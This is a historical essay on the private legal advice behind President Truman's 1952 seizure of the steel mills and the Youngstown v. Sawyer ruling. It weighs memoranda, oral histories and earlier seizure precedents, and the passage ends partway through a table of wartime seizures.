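# The private legal advice behind Truman's seizure of the steel mills

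## What did Truman do in April 1952, and who was advising him?

On the night of 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry S. Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take control of most of the American steel industry. The steelworkers' union was about to strike, and Truman believed a stoppage would cut off ammunition to the troops in Korea. No act of Congress authorized the takeover. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the president had no power to take the mills. The steelworkers walked out the same day and stayed out until 24 July.

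Lawyers know the case as *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, or the steel seizure case. A seizure here means the government taking legal control of a business. The ruling is still the natural place to start when a president considers moving against a private company, including an AI lab, without Congress. Truman did not expect to lose. "Really no one expected" it, Korman writes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a primer on the case. That is a little strong, since at least one lawyer on the White House staff had doubts, but the defeat did come as a shock. Truman had lawyers on his staff and in the Justice Department, so someone must have advised him.

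### A pay dispute that turned on prices

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Truman sent troops, but Congress never declared war, and the fighting was officially a United Nations "police action." By April 1952 the United States had taken more than 100,000 casualties and the peace talks were going badly. At home the war had brought a draft, inflation, and federal limits on wages and prices. Truman's popularity had fallen during the war, and some people had started calling it "Harry's War."

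An ordinary pay dispute reached the president because of the price limits. David Feller, a lawyer for the steelworkers' union in 1952, writes in *Thoughts About the Steel Seizure Case* (2003) that the steel companies had usually raised prices by about double what a pay raise cost them. Under wartime controls they needed the government's permission to do that, so they offered the union nothing until they knew what they could charge.

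The union's contracts were due to run out on 31 December 1951. On 22 December Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body with members from industry, labor and the general public, and the union agreed to keep working in the meantime. The Board could recommend terms but not impose them. On 20 March 1952 it recommended a raise averaging 13¼ cents an hour for 1952 and another 2½ cents the following January, along with paid holidays, extra pay on Sundays and a "union shop," meaning that new workers would have to join the union or pay it fees. (Korman gives the commonly quoted figure of 26 cents an hour, which evidently includes the benefits.) The union accepted, but the companies refused to accept unless they could raise the price of steel by about $12 a ton.

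In his broadcast of 8 April, Truman said the steel companies were making about $19.50 on every ton and that the price-control law already entitled them to nearly $3 more (Truman Library, 1952). The Board's terms would cost them $4 or $5 a ton, he said, leaving a profit of $17 or $18, compared with a little over $11 in the three years before the war. With the $12 price increase they wanted, they would make $26 or $27. Truman called this "about the most outrageous thing I ever heard of."

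These numbers come from a speech meant to put the companies in the wrong, and Feller was hardly neutral either. But the settlement supports the speech on the point that the companies were holding out for a higher price, whether or not $12 was outrageous. By Feller's account, they settled only after the government agreed to a price increase almost twice what its own formula allowed.

With talks stalled, the union gave notice on 4 April that it would strike at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. Truman told the country that the government had no stockpile of the kinds of steel it needed for defense, and that a shutdown would soon stop production of shells and bombs for Korea. He chose not to use the procedures Congress had provided for such disputes, including the Taft-Hartley injunction, a court order that delays a strike for 80 days.

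### What the order changed

The Truman Library's text of *Executive Order 10340* (1952) gives the signing time as 9:50 p.m., forty minutes before Truman went on the air. Truman directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of whichever plants Sawyer thought necessary for national defense and to keep them running. A list of more than eighty companies followed, from United States Steel to makers of strapping and steel barrels.

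For his authority Truman cited "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as Commander in Chief, but he named no particular law. In court, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recorded, the government's lawyers said that he had "inherent power" to act in such an emergency, meaning authority that a president claims from the Constitution itself, with no statute granting it. No provision of the Constitution expressly allows a president to take over a steel mill, and the government did not claim that one did. Its lawyers argued that a power to prevent a national catastrophe follows from three general phrases about the presidency, taken together: the president holds "the executive power," must see that the laws are carried out, and commands the armed forces.

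Almost nothing changed inside the mills. Truman's order left the managers in their jobs and let the companies keep paying dividends and interest. Sawyer sent telegrams that night making each company's president an "operating manager" for the United States. According to Korman, the only differences at first were that the mills were to fly the American flag and the government would keep a separate set of books. Feller says the seizure changed "absolutely nothing" apart from the flag. The union called off its strike, and the men went to work for the same bosses at the same pay.

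One paragraph of the order, though, let Sawyer set wages and working conditions for as long as the government held the plants. In Korman's account, Truman hoped the threat of a government-imposed raise would push the companies into a quick settlement, and it nearly did. On 3 May the two sides met at the White House while Sawyer was still free to change wages. Feller calls these the first real negotiations of the dispute. He had already been told to start drafting the settlement when word came that the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case and had barred any raise in the meantime. The talks stopped at once. For the companies, then, the danger in the seizure was that the government would raise wages and leave them unable to recover the money by raising prices.

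Truman told Congress about the seizure the next morning. In his *Special Message to the Congress Reporting on the Situation in the Steel Industry*, Truman (1952) wrote that he had acted "with the utmost reluctance" and found the idea of government-run mills distasteful. He offered to work with Congress on any legislation it might want, but said he did not think immediate congressional action was essential. Congress passed no legislation to support or stop him.

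### Eight weeks in court

Lawyers for two of the companies were at a judge's front door less than an hour after Truman finished speaking. They wanted an injunction, a court order requiring someone to do something or stop doing it. Because a full trial can take months, a court may first issue a preliminary injunction, which preserves or changes the situation until the case is decided. A temporary restraining order is even quicker but lasts only days, and the companies began by asking for one.

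Judge Alexander Holtzoff heard the steel companies' request on 9 April and denied it, saying that he was extremely hesitant to nullify an act of the president. His ruling was a clear example of judicial deference, a court's readiness to accept the executive's judgment, especially on national security. The White House was counting on more deference, but the case then passed to Judge David Pine, who did not defer to the government.

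The dates below follow the U.S. Supreme Court opinion where it supplies them, and otherwise mostly Korman.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 1951 | The union gives notice that it will strike when its contracts expire on 31 December. |
| 22 December | Truman refers the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board. The union later puts off its strike. |
| 10 January to 26 February 1952 | The Board holds hearings. |
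| 20 March | The Board recommends terms. The union accepts them and the companies refuse. |
| 4 April | The union calls a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. |
| 8 April | Truman signs Executive Order 10340 and announces the seizure. |
| 9 April | Truman reports to Congress. Judge Holtzoff refuses a temporary restraining order. |
| 24 and 25 April | Judge Pine hears the companies' request for a preliminary injunction. |
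| 29 April | Pine rules against the government. The steelworkers strike. |
| 30 April | Pine's injunction takes formal effect. The Court of Appeals suspends it the same day, by five votes to four. |
| 1 May | The union ends its strike at Truman's request. |
| 3 May | The Supreme Court takes the case, leaves the mills in government hands and forbids any wage increase. |
| 12 May | The Supreme Court begins hearing argument. |
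| 16 May | The justices discuss the case in private. |
| 2 June | The Supreme Court rules against Truman. |

Feller was in the courtroom on 2 June. As soon as he heard the result, he slipped out to a public telephone and called the union's president, Philip Murray, who at first did not believe him. Murray then called the strike, possibly before all the justices had finished reading their opinions.

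### The people around the president

Truman's White House was small. Harold Enarson, who worked there on labor disputes, told Geselbracht, Sowell and colleagues (1997), in *Harold L. Enarson Oral History Interview*, that it had two centers of power. John Steelman's office dealt largely with wages, prices and the war effort, while Charles Murphy was the president's lawyer, speechwriter and confidant. Ten people matter most to the story of the legal advice:

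- Charles Murphy was Special Counsel to the President.
- David Stowe, an Administrative Assistant to the President, specialized in labor and worked easily with both Murphy and Steelman.
- Milton Kayle, a 29-year-old lawyer, was a Special Assistant who reported to Murphy and Stowe.
- John Steelman, a former labor conciliator, had the title of The Assistant to the President (Enarson remembered him leaning on the "The") and was also acting head of defense mobilization, because the previous head had resigned over the steel dispute.
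- Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, held the mills for the government and so became the defendant in the lawsuit.
- John Snyder, the Secretary of the Treasury, was an old friend of Truman's.
- Philip Perlman was Solicitor General, the official who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, and was also running the Justice Department as Acting Attorney General, Truman having just dismissed the Attorney General, J. Howard McGrath.
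- Holmes Baldridge, an Assistant Attorney General, defended the seizure in front of Pine.
- Tom Clark had been Truman's Attorney General until 1949 and was now a justice of the Supreme Court.
- Fred Vinson, the Chief Justice, had been Snyder's predecessor at the Treasury and, according to Korman, still gave Truman advice behind the scenes.

Not all of them dealt with Truman directly. Murphy and Stowe attended the early-morning staff meeting in the Oval Office, where Truman discussed the day's events and gave out assignments (Kayle 2003, *A View From the Inside*). Kayle worked a level below and had to pass his views up through them. Enarson says he knew only in a general way about the discussions that led to the seizure. A staff member could therefore know a great deal about the steel dispute without having heard what anyone said to Truman about the law.

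Some of the evidence for what Truman was told before he signed, and by whom, is in documents from the time. The steel files at the Truman Library, for example, include a memorandum from Kayle to Stowe. Such documents are the best evidence, though a memo to Stowe proves only what Stowe received. Much of the rest comes from interviews recorded years later. Morrissey (1963), in *David H. Stowe Oral History Interview, July 27 and December 7, 1963*, interviewed Stowe eleven years after the seizure, and interviewed Steelman the same year. Hess (1969), in *Oral History Interview with Charles S. Murphy*, interviewed Murphy after seventeen years. Johnson (1983), in *Milton P. Kayle Oral History Interview*, interviewed Kayle after thirty years, and Enarson gave his interview after forty-four.

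Memories this old can be wrong even when the witness was close to the events and had no obvious reason to shade the facts. Feller, writing half a century later and without any records, says the final strike lasted three weeks, when it lasted more than seven. Enarson names Arthur Flemming as the head of defense mobilization during the crisis, but the job had belonged to Charles Wilson and then, on an acting basis, to Enarson's boss. Neither mistake concerns the legal advice. The claim Korman states most flatly is that Truman privately asked Vinson about the seizure beforehand and heard that it would probably stand. It is also the hardest to check, because a Chief Justice who gave a president that answer would have every reason not to write it down.

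## What did Truman believe, and what did his staff tell him?

The White House staff left more records than the Chief Justice did, and several of them later talked about the steel dispute. In early April 1952, Truman could get a Taft-Hartley injunction, seize the mills under either Section 18 of the Selective Service Act or the Defense Production Act, ask Congress for a new law, or rely on inherent presidential power. He chose the last option, which needed only his signature.

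### An injunction against the union

Taft-Hartley would have left the mills with their owners and put the pressure on the workers. If the president thought a strike would endanger the nation's health or safety, he could appoint a board of inquiry. After the board reported, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to stop the strike for up to 80 days while the two sides kept bargaining. Near the end of that period, the workers would vote on the employers' last offer. If they rejected it, they could strike, and the president could do little except report to Congress.

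In his broadcast of 8 April, Truman objected that a board of inquiry would need a week or two to report and that the mills would shut down in the meantime. This is not very convincing, because he could have appointed the board well before the deadline. The Act covered threatened strikes as well as actual ones, and the companies had turned down the Wage Stabilization Board's terms in March. He argued more convincingly that the union had already put off its strike for 99 days, longer than the Act could have made it wait.

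Stowe remembered the long wait in terms of fairness to Philip Murray, the union's president, who had kept the men at work at Truman's request. In *David H. Stowe Oral History Interview, March 18, 1976* (Hill and Stilley, 1985), Stowe explained that Truman was not going to "hit him over the head with an 80-day club." Stowe got some details wrong. He put the delay at 125 days and thought the strike had already started when Truman made his choice. But his explanation fits what Truman said at the time, so the memory is probably genuine.

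In a primer for the Robert H. Jackson Center, Korman goes further and says that Truman and his staff never gave serious thought to using the Act, which Truman had vetoed. But the Truman Library's *Steel Strike, 1952*, a list of the papers in one of Stowe's folders, includes two memoranda on whether to invoke the Act's emergency provisions in the steel dispute and another called "Reasons for Not Utilizing Taft-Hartley Procedures." The list gives no dates for them, so they could have been written before the seizure or in the weeks afterward, when critics were asking why Truman had not used the Act.

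The staff members who knew the Act best disliked it. Enarson told Geselbracht and colleagues that he had helped draft the 1947 veto message with David Bell, a colleague at the Bureau of the Budget who later wrote speeches for Truman. Enarson later wrote his doctoral dissertation on emergency labor disputes, and felt strongly that nobody had found the answer to them. Kayle wrote a study of the Act in 1948 that he later called "a pejorative report," and Senate Democrats used most of it. Kayle told Johnson that he and Stowe afterward tried to move Truman away from demanding complete repeal, but they still thought the emergency provisions in particular needed changing. Truman was unlikely to hear much of a case for an injunction from these advisers.

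The administration also had a bargaining reason not to use Taft-Hartley. An injunction would bind only the union. The companies could wait out the 80 days while the men worked at the old pay, and would be under no pressure to settle without a large price increase. Kayle says the administration wanted the industry to know from the start that it could not sit back and count on Taft-Hartley.

### The two seizure statutes

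Section 18 did allow the president to seize a plant, but only if the government had placed an order under that section for goods the armed forces needed and the company had failed to fill it. On 8 April the mills were still running. To use Section 18, officials would have had to place orders with dozens of companies and wait for each to fall short. The section was also poorly suited to the situation because much of the steel for the war went to firms that made tanks and shells, not directly to the government.

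Stowe gave Hill and Stilley a different explanation. He recalled that everybody had said to use the Selective Service Act until the Justice Department "quite properly" pointed out that Congress had dropped the necessary language when it last renewed the law. Relying on the act would have been "a tricky argument," he said, because anyone reading the new version would have to conclude that Congress did not want the president to have the power.

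Stowe was wrong if he meant that Section 18 was no longer in force. That June, the Supreme Court cited the Selective Service Act as one of two laws that let a president take property under certain conditions. Stowe may have been thinking of a 1943 law, by then expired, that let the president seize plants during labor disputes. In that case the Justice Department's point was presumably that Congress had not kept a seizure power for strikes, which was true. It is less clear whether Section 18 could have worked anyway. Justice Clark, who voted against Truman, wrote in his opinion that the government had never explained why it could not have followed the section in time.

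The Defense Production Act let the government requisition equipment and materials for national defense, but taking land and buildings was harder. To get a steel mill, the government would have had to condemn it in court, as it would condemn land for a highway, and pay the owner. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that this procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. That may be so, but they made the argument after the seizure, and no dated paper in Stowe's folder has a title that refers to the Act.

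Kayle was familiar with the Defense Production Act. He was a lawyer at the Office of Defense Mobilization from February to September 1951 and worked mainly on the Act, including that year's amendments. He also briefed the head of the agency before hearings in Congress. Yet when he described both this work and the steel dispute to Johnson, he did not mention using the Act to take the mills. The most likely explanation is that nobody on the staff thought it a serious possibility, though this is a guess based on his silence.

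In his 2003 article, Kayle complained that the statutory routes had "complicated and indecisive enforcement consequences." He did not go through them one by one.

### A new law from Congress

A law authorizing the seizure would have removed most of the doubt about Truman's authority, but nobody could say how long Congress would take to pass one. The Robert H. Jackson Center primer says Truman did not ask for a law because he believed Congress would not act quickly enough. The strike call of 4 April left him only four days, but by then he had known for about two weeks that the companies were refusing the Board's terms, and he could have gone to Congress during that time.

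Truman did not object in principle to asking Congress first. Hechler (2003) points out in *Presidential Power and Truman's Seizure of the Steel Mills* that during the national railroad strike of 1946, Truman went before Congress and proposed a law to draft the strikers into the Army. In 1952 he seized the mills before reporting to Congress and promised to abide by its decision, which left it to Congress to stop him.

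Truman also avoided a risk by reporting to Congress after the seizure instead of asking for approval first. If Congress had voted no, he would have had to give up the seizure or openly defy the vote.

### Inherent power

Inherent power required no procedure, so Truman could sign an order in the evening and have the mills in government hands before the midnight deadline. Seizure also let the government threaten the companies with a wage increase, which it could not do through an injunction.

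The accounts differ on how the staff arrived at seizure. In the Robert H. Jackson Center primer, Korman has Truman's advisers urging him to seize the mills on his authority as chief executive and commander in chief. Stowe, talking to Hill and Stilley, made seizure sound more like the option left after the Justice Department had ruled out the Selective Service Act. "The decision was made," he said, without saying who made or recommended it. He did say that Murphy was working with him and Steelman on what legal steps the president should take, so Murphy is the most likely person to have brought Truman the legal advice.

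The advisers could draw on what Tom Clark had written as Attorney General in support of inherent emergency powers. They also checked whether the emergency was real. Kayle told Johnson that he canvassed the Defense Department, which reassured him that it was. The Department was a natural place to ask, but it was also the customer for the steel and had good reason to say it could not do without it. Kayle came to think that the government probably lost because the Court did not believe there was a shortage.

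Truman's lawyers stopped relying on the order's reference to "laws" almost at once. On 9 April, according to the New Rockford Transcript (2022), a North Dakota newspaper, Baldridge told the court that the seizure rested on "the inherent executive powers of the President" and not on any statute.

The advice on the Selective Service Act should have worried everyone at this point. If Stowe remembered it correctly, the Justice Department had warned that Congress's decision to leave out a seizure power would count against Truman. That warning applies equally to a claim of inherent power, because a court that considers what Congress wanted will do so whether the president cites a statute or the Constitution. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022), the steel companies' lawyers made this kind of argument, saying that Congress had refused to grant such a power when it debated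 Taft-Hartley in 1947. Even in 1976, Stowe showed no sign of having noticed the connection.

### What the staff wrote down

Kayle recalls sending Stowe a memorandum on 1 April 1952, a week before Truman signed the order, that "pointed out the questionable legal basis of seizure." The union did not call its 9 April strike until 4 April. If Kayle's date is right, the staff was discussing seizure and its legal weakness before the union set its final deadline.

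The exact date suggests that Kayle had the memorandum, or at least a note of it, in front of him when he wrote his article. The list of papers in Stowe's folder has nothing with that date. Another Truman Library list includes memoranda from Kayle to Stowe but gives no dates, and the one he describes may be among them. He did not mention it when Johnson interviewed him in 1982, although he said he had analyzed various proposals from the Justice Department. The memorandum he hoped to find in the files then was one he had written after the Supreme Court's ruling.

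Kayle's description also leaves out which legal basis he had questioned. He may have doubted that a president had inherent power to seize the mills, or that Section 18 covered the situation, as the Justice Department apparently did. A warning about inherent power would have been a reason not to seize the mills without Congress, while one about Section 18 could have pushed Truman toward inherent power. Kayle plainly meant his readers in 2003 to think he had warned that Truman might lose in the Supreme Court, but the five words he gives are not enough to establish which basis he had doubted.

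The other papers are less useful than their titles suggest. The table sorts the most relevant ones by the dates on the Truman Library list and adds Kayle's memorandum based on his own account.

| Date | Paper |
|---|---|
| 5 February 1952 | Kayle to Stowe, with an attachment |
| 27 March | Enarson to Stowe, with an attachment |
| 28 March | Enarson and Kayle to Stowe |
| 1 April, according to Kayle | Kayle to Stowe on the "questionable legal basis" |
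| **8 April** | **Truman seizes the mills** |
| 22 May | Murphy to Stowe and David Bell, with attachments |
| 3 June | Analysis of the Supreme Court's opinions |
| No date given | "Statutory Authorization for Seizure" |
| No date given | "Seizure Authority in Section 18 of the Universal Military Training and Service Act" (the Selective Service Act under its newer name) |
| No date given | Three papers on using or not using Taft-Hartley |
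| No date given | A memorandum to Baldridge |

Murphy wrote his memorandum to Stowe and Bell six weeks after the seizure, when the case was already before the Supreme Court, so it was not part of the advice behind the seizure.

"Statutory Authorization for Seizure" is harder to date. Someone might have written it in March to find a law to rely on, in April to help the government's lawyers, or after the defeat while working on a bill for Congress. Its place in Stowe's folder doesn't establish when it was written, because the folder also contains letters from August 1954. The Section 18 paper has the same problem. The title "Reasons for Not Utilizing Taft-Hartley Procedures" suggests that Truman had already made up his mind, but he might have done that in March.

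None of the listed papers from before the seizure has a title that mentions the law. The memoranda of late March may well discuss it, since Kayle was a lawyer and helped write one of them, but their titles name only the sender and the recipient. Kayle's memorandum of 1 April is the best evidence that anyone on the staff raised a legal doubt before the seizure.

Kayle wrote in 2003 that the president and his advisers had "clearly" been aware that they might lose. His memorandum supports that claim about Stowe, but it supports it about Truman only if Stowe passed the warning on. Stowe had plenty of chances to do so. He told Hill and Stilley that, besides the morning staff meeting, Truman kept a couple of hours free every afternoon for anything that needed longer. But in his account of the steel decision, Stowe did not mention a memorandum from Kayle or any warning about inherent power.

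### Truman's idea of the presidency

Truman may not have needed much persuading. Ken Hechler, a former Princeton teacher who did historical research for him in the White House, thinks the seizure followed from a view of the office that Truman had held for most of his life. As a boy with weak eyes, Truman read biographies in the library instead of going to the playground, and he came to believe that great men create events. Hechler says Truman admired Andrew Jackson for taking on the national bank and Woodrow Wilson for the way he led Congress. The staff once found Truman reading a life of Charlemagne shortly before he went on the air to talk about Korea.

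Hechler also quotes a passage from Theodore Roosevelt's autobiography that, he says, bolstered Truman's view. Roosevelt held that executive power was "limited only by specific restrictions and prohibitions" in the Constitution or in laws that Congress had the authority to pass. Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, disagreed, holding that a president had to be able to trace every power he used to a grant in the Constitution or a statute.

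No law expressly barred the president from seizing a steel mill, and none authorized him to seize one in the way Truman did. Roosevelt's theory therefore favors Truman, and Taft's favors the companies. But even Roosevelt accepted that Congress could set limits. The companies could accept his theory and still argue that Congress had set one in 1947, when it let the president seek injunctions against emergency strikes but chose not to give him the power of seizure. Truman would then also have had to argue that Congress could not take the power away or had not really tried to.

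Truman had recently won a similar dispute. Early in 1951 he decided to send American troops to Europe to strengthen NATO. Members of Congress who opposed this, including Senator Robert Taft, co-sponsor of the Taft-Hartley Act, introduced resolutions that would have required him to get congressional approval. Truman insisted that he did not need it. The troops went, nobody tested the question in court, and in Hechler's words "the president prevailed." But the Senate did pass a resolution that approved sending four divisions and said he should send no more without the approval of Congress.

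If Truman took encouragement from this, he chose a poor comparison. A president who moves troops is exercising something close to his central power as commander in chief, and a senator who objects has no obvious way to sue him. The steel companies had their own property at stake and could sue at once. Hechler is right to treat the two episodes as the same claim of power, but they were very different as lawsuits.

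Hechler wrote his account half a century after the seizure to defend a president he admired. He shows convincingly that the seizure was in character for Truman, but he cites nothing from April 1952 in which Truman gives Roosevelt's theory or the troops dispute as a reason for taking the mills.

Truman's colleagues disagree about whether he thought he was stretching his powers. Korman writes in the Robert H. Jackson Center primer that to Truman the seizure was "not a stretch." Kayle, talking to Johnson, imagined Truman saying that if he stretched the Constitution, he did it openly and would let the Court judge him. Kayle was contrasting Truman with Richard Nixon and the secrecy of Watergate, so he had a reason to portray Truman as knowingly submitting to the Court's judgment. The two versions are compatible if Truman knew others would call the seizure a stretch and was confident they were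 wrong.

### Did the advice make any difference?

Stowe said that Truman wanted advice and used it. He told Hill and Stilley that Truman would often give the same question to two or three people, without telling them he had done so, and read all their papers before he decided. Hechler remembered Truman catching out Averell Harriman, then his Secretary of Commerce, by asking about details in the body of a report when Harriman had read only the summary. Neither Stowe nor Hechler was neutral about Truman, but their details are specific enough to believe. If a careful legal memorandum had reached Truman's desk, he would probably have read it.

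Even when Truman read a staff paper, it may not have changed his mind, and in some of the staff's own stories the decision came before the research. The night before he fired General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, Truman asked Hechler for a memorandum on Abraham Lincoln's trouble with General George McClellan, and he used it to explain what he was doing. Hechler says Truman generally wanted facts to flesh out principles he had already formed. The day after the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in the steel case, Murphy asked Kayle to explain what was wrong with the decision on one sheet of paper, preferably in a paragraph, because Truman was going to dinner with Justice Hugo Black. Kayle wrote that the majority had substituted its judgment for the president's on how serious the emergency was. He told Johnson he did not know whether Truman ever saw the explanation.

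Advice seems to have affected how Truman seized the mills more than whether he did. The Justice Department's objection apparently led him to drop the Selective Service Act as a basis for the seizure. He had his own reasons to avoid Taft-Hartley, since he had vetoed the law and felt he owed something to Murray, and his advisers agreed with him. Once an injunction was ruled out and the statutes looked too slow or too risky, his view of the presidency made it easy to rely on inherent power. A junior lawyer's doubts were unlikely to stop him, especially if Vinson had privately told him that the seizure would stand.

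### Was he badly advised?

Historians often say that Truman got bad advice about steel, as Kayle concedes, and the major biographers also accuse him of acting recklessly or on impulse. These are different complaints, because the quality of the advice would hardly have mattered if he acted on impulse instead of listening to his advisers.

The complaint that Truman acted on impulse is the weaker one, because his staff had had time to think about the choice he made. Truman had sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board in December, and Stowe and Steelman had then held three series of meetings with the two sides. Enarson and Kayle were writing to Stowe about steel in March. Many Americans did find the seizure rash at the time, according to The Saturday Evening Post. Some of the hurry on 8 April came from Truman's own decision not to start a Taft-Hartley inquiry or go to Congress earlier.

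Kayle responds to the charge of bad advice by arguing that the White House knew the risk and had a plan. It aimed to press the companies into a settlement, which would have ended the lawsuit. If the companies asked for an injunction first, a court would probably rule on practical grounds without deciding the constitutional question. If the case reached the Supreme Court, Truman and his senior staff felt they would win. Kayle blames the defeat mostly on what happened in Judge Pine's courtroom.

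He was defending his own work as well as Truman's, but there is evidence for part of his answer. The near-settlement of 3 May suggests that the seizure put pressure on the companies, although Kayle's statement of the aim dates from 2003.

By his own account, Kayle warned that the legal basis was questionable, and the people above him still expected to win. That largely clears him of blame, but not the advisers who knew of the doubt and judged it too small to matter. He also does not say that anyone prepared for a loss in court, for example by having a Taft-Hartley board ready or a bill waiting in Congress. Stowe told Hill and Stilley that the ruling left the government facing a very difficult strike "with practically no weapons to deal with it."

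The bargaining plan also depended on the law more than Kayle admits. The companies had reason to fear a government pay raise only while they thought the government might keep the mills long enough to impose one. Their good lawyers could see that Truman had no statute authorizing the seizure. The weaker his legal position looked, the more sense it made for the companies to refuse to settle and wait for a judge to rule.

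## Which earlier opinions and seizures did the advisers rely on?

Truman's lawyers had no statute to cite, so they had to show that presidents already held the power he was claiming. For this they could point to the opinions of earlier attorneys general and to earlier presidents' seizures of businesses. Solicitor General Perlman used both at the beginning of May 1952 in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case. He listed Abraham Lincoln's takeover of the railroad and telegraph lines between Washington and Annapolis in 1861, Woodrow Wilson's seizure of the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in 1918, and twelve seizures by Franklin Roosevelt from 1941 to 1943. He also cited Roosevelt's attorneys general Frank Murphy, Robert Jackson and Francis Biddle.

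Perlman wrote this more than three weeks after the seizure, so it proves what the government relied on in court but only suggests what Truman's advisers had in mind on 8 April. He also left out a letter that Tom Clark wrote in his last year as Attorney General. It was the one opinion Truman had certainly heard of, because he had discussed it with reporters.

### Clark's letter to the Senate

Later writers quote Clark as calling the president's inherent power in an emergency "exceedingly great." Some date the letter to 1947, which is almost certainly wrong. Jackson, by then a Supreme Court justice, gave the date as 2 February 1949 in a footnote to his opinion in the steel case. Green (1949), a socialist journalist, covered the letter as news that month in *Truman Claims Right to Injunction Power*, and Preis (1949), another socialist journalist, reported that Truman endorsed it on 4 February.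 Clark was also commenting on a bill to replace Taft-Hartley, and Taft-Hartley itself became law only in June 1947. The wrong date may come from the United Mine Workers case, which Clark cited in the letter and had argued in January 1947.

The bill called for a thirty-day cooling-off period when a strike threatened the nation's health or security. Both sides were to carry on under the old terms while officials investigated. But the bill dropped the Taft-Hartley injunction and set no penalty for a union that walked out anyway, so Republican senators asked how the government would enforce it. Clark replied that the government could still go to court and, by Green's account, held that it always had that right unless Congress had specifically taken it away.

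Clark was writing about injunctions, which are very different from a power to seize steel mills. A president has to persuade a judge to grant an injunction, but can seize a plant first and leave the owner to go to court. Clark was also assuming that Congress would pass the bill, which would give both sides a legal duty to keep working. Jackson compared the letter to a 1930 case in which the Supreme Court let a union enforce a railroad's duties under a federal law that contained no penalties. On that reading, Clark was saying only that courts can enforce a statute even when Congress does not specify how.

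Jackson may have made the letter sound more limited than it was, since he was explaining why it didn't help Truman. Green had the opposite bias, because she wrote for a Trotskyist weekly and thought dictators relied on "inherent powers." Neither repeats the words "exceedingly great," which do sound like a claim about the presidency in general, but even Green describes the letter as being about injunctions.

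Clark said the government could act unless Congress had deprived it of the power. That exception mattered more in 1952 than the rule itself, because a lawyer advising Truman had to ask whether Congress had done so for seizures, and the letter did not help answer that question.

Truman went further than Clark had in the letter. He told reporters that his Attorney General considered the president's powers sufficient for such emergencies, and that in an emergency a president had "immense power to do what is right for the country." He saw no need to put this in the bill. Senator Taft disagreed at once. "I don't know of any inherent right of the President to get injunctions," he said, and told the administration to write the power into law if it wanted it. Senator Wayne Morse, also a Republican, accused the administration of telling labor that it opposed injunctions while telling the public that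 it could get them anyway. By early 1949, Truman's chief lawyer had told him he could act in an emergency without a specific law, Truman had said so in public, and leading senators had rejected the idea.

According to Jackson, neither side cited the letter to the Supreme Court in 1952. Perlman may have thought it awkward to quote Clark in front of him now that he was a justice, or he may have noticed that the letter had little to do with seizure.

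### The Mine Workers case

The precedent Clark cited did involve a seizure. In May 1946 Truman took over the country's soft-coal mines under the War Labor Disputes Act, the 1943 seizure law. That November the miners' leader, John L. Lewis, declared the union's agreement with the government over. When Lewis ignored a judge's order to call off the strike, the judge held him and the union in contempt.

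Clark argued the case before the Supreme Court himself on 14 January 1947. He reminded the justices that they had agreed to hear it before the Court of Appeals did because the public interest required a quick answer (Clark, 1947, *Text of Argument Made by Attorney General Tom C. Clark*). They would do the same in the steel case. The union relied on the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which bars federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labor disputes. The Court ruled for the government. The majority reasoned that Congress had not mentioned the government in the act and had not meant to stop it from protecting itself when it was running the mines and employing the miners.

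A statute authorized Truman's seizure in that case, so nobody had to decide whether a president could seize a mine without one. That authority had expired by the time Clark wrote to the Senate. Under the 1943 law, the power to seize more plants ended on 31 December 1946, and the power to keep running those already seized ended on 30 June 1947.

Clark used the case to show that the government could get an injunction when a labor law did not mention it, and that reasoning did not depend entirely on the expired law. The case was still weak support for injunctions in ordinary strikes, because the government had been the miners' employer. It was nearly useless as support for seizing steel mills. The government's lawyers more or less admitted this in 1952, when they cited it as an example of a seizure that no one could question because Congress had authorized it.

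### Jackson's defense of the 1941 seizure

The North American Aviation seizure looked much closer to Truman's. On 9 June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt took over the company's aircraft plant in Inglewood, California, to end a strike. Jackson, then Attorney General, defended the seizure in a public statement.

Jackson began with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. Congress had passed laws to enlarge the Army, strengthen the Navy and send arms to Britain under the Lend-Lease program. A strike that stopped aircraft production interfered with all of them. Jackson argued that the president could draw on these laws together and choose how to carry them out. As Commander in Chief, the president also should not let the armed forces run short of supplies Congress had already paid for. Jackson concluded that the president had an inherent duty "to keep the defense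 efforts of the United States a going concern."

Perlman could reuse nearly all of this for steel. Congress had voted enormous sums for weapons since 1950, weapons need steel, and a strike would have stopped production. But the link to the president's duties was weaker in 1952. North American was building military planes for the government, while the steel companies mostly sold to the firms that built them. If that link was enough to justify a seizure, the same reasoning would seem to let a president seize the coal mines that supplied the steel mills, or the power companies that supplied everyone.

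Eleven years later Jackson voted against Truman and said the 1941 seizure was not a precedent because the steel case shared none of its circumstances. North American had contracts directly with the government, he wrote, and pickets were keeping other workers from government-owned machinery and materials in the plant. The owners had all but consented to the takeover. The strike broke the union's own contract, and national labor leaders approved of ending it.

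Jackson's claim that the seizure had also followed congressional policy is weaker. A 1940 law did let the government seize a plant whose owner refused its orders. But North American had not refused anything, and Clark pointed out in his 1952 opinion that the law covered producers who "refused" to deliver, not those who "failed" to. Representative Will Whittington said in 1941 that the Attorney General had never claimed to be using that law, and that the government was relying on the president's power as Commander in Chief. Jackson's later account ties the seizure more closely to statute than his original defense did.

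Jackson answered anyone who might quote his earlier words against him by writing, "I should not bind present judicial judgment by earlier partisan advocacy." He published that sentence in June 1952, so an adviser in April could not have read it. But in 1941 newspapers had reported the facts that set the North American seizure apart.

### Counting the earlier seizures

Justice Felix Frankfurter, who also voted against Truman, sorted the seizures of both world wars by the authority behind them. The table follows his count, which stops in June 1943, when Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act. The information about contracts comes from Jackson.

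| Seizures | Number | What stood behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, First World War | 11 | A statute, or one the government said it was using |
| Roosevelt, 1941 to June 1943 | 3 | A statute |
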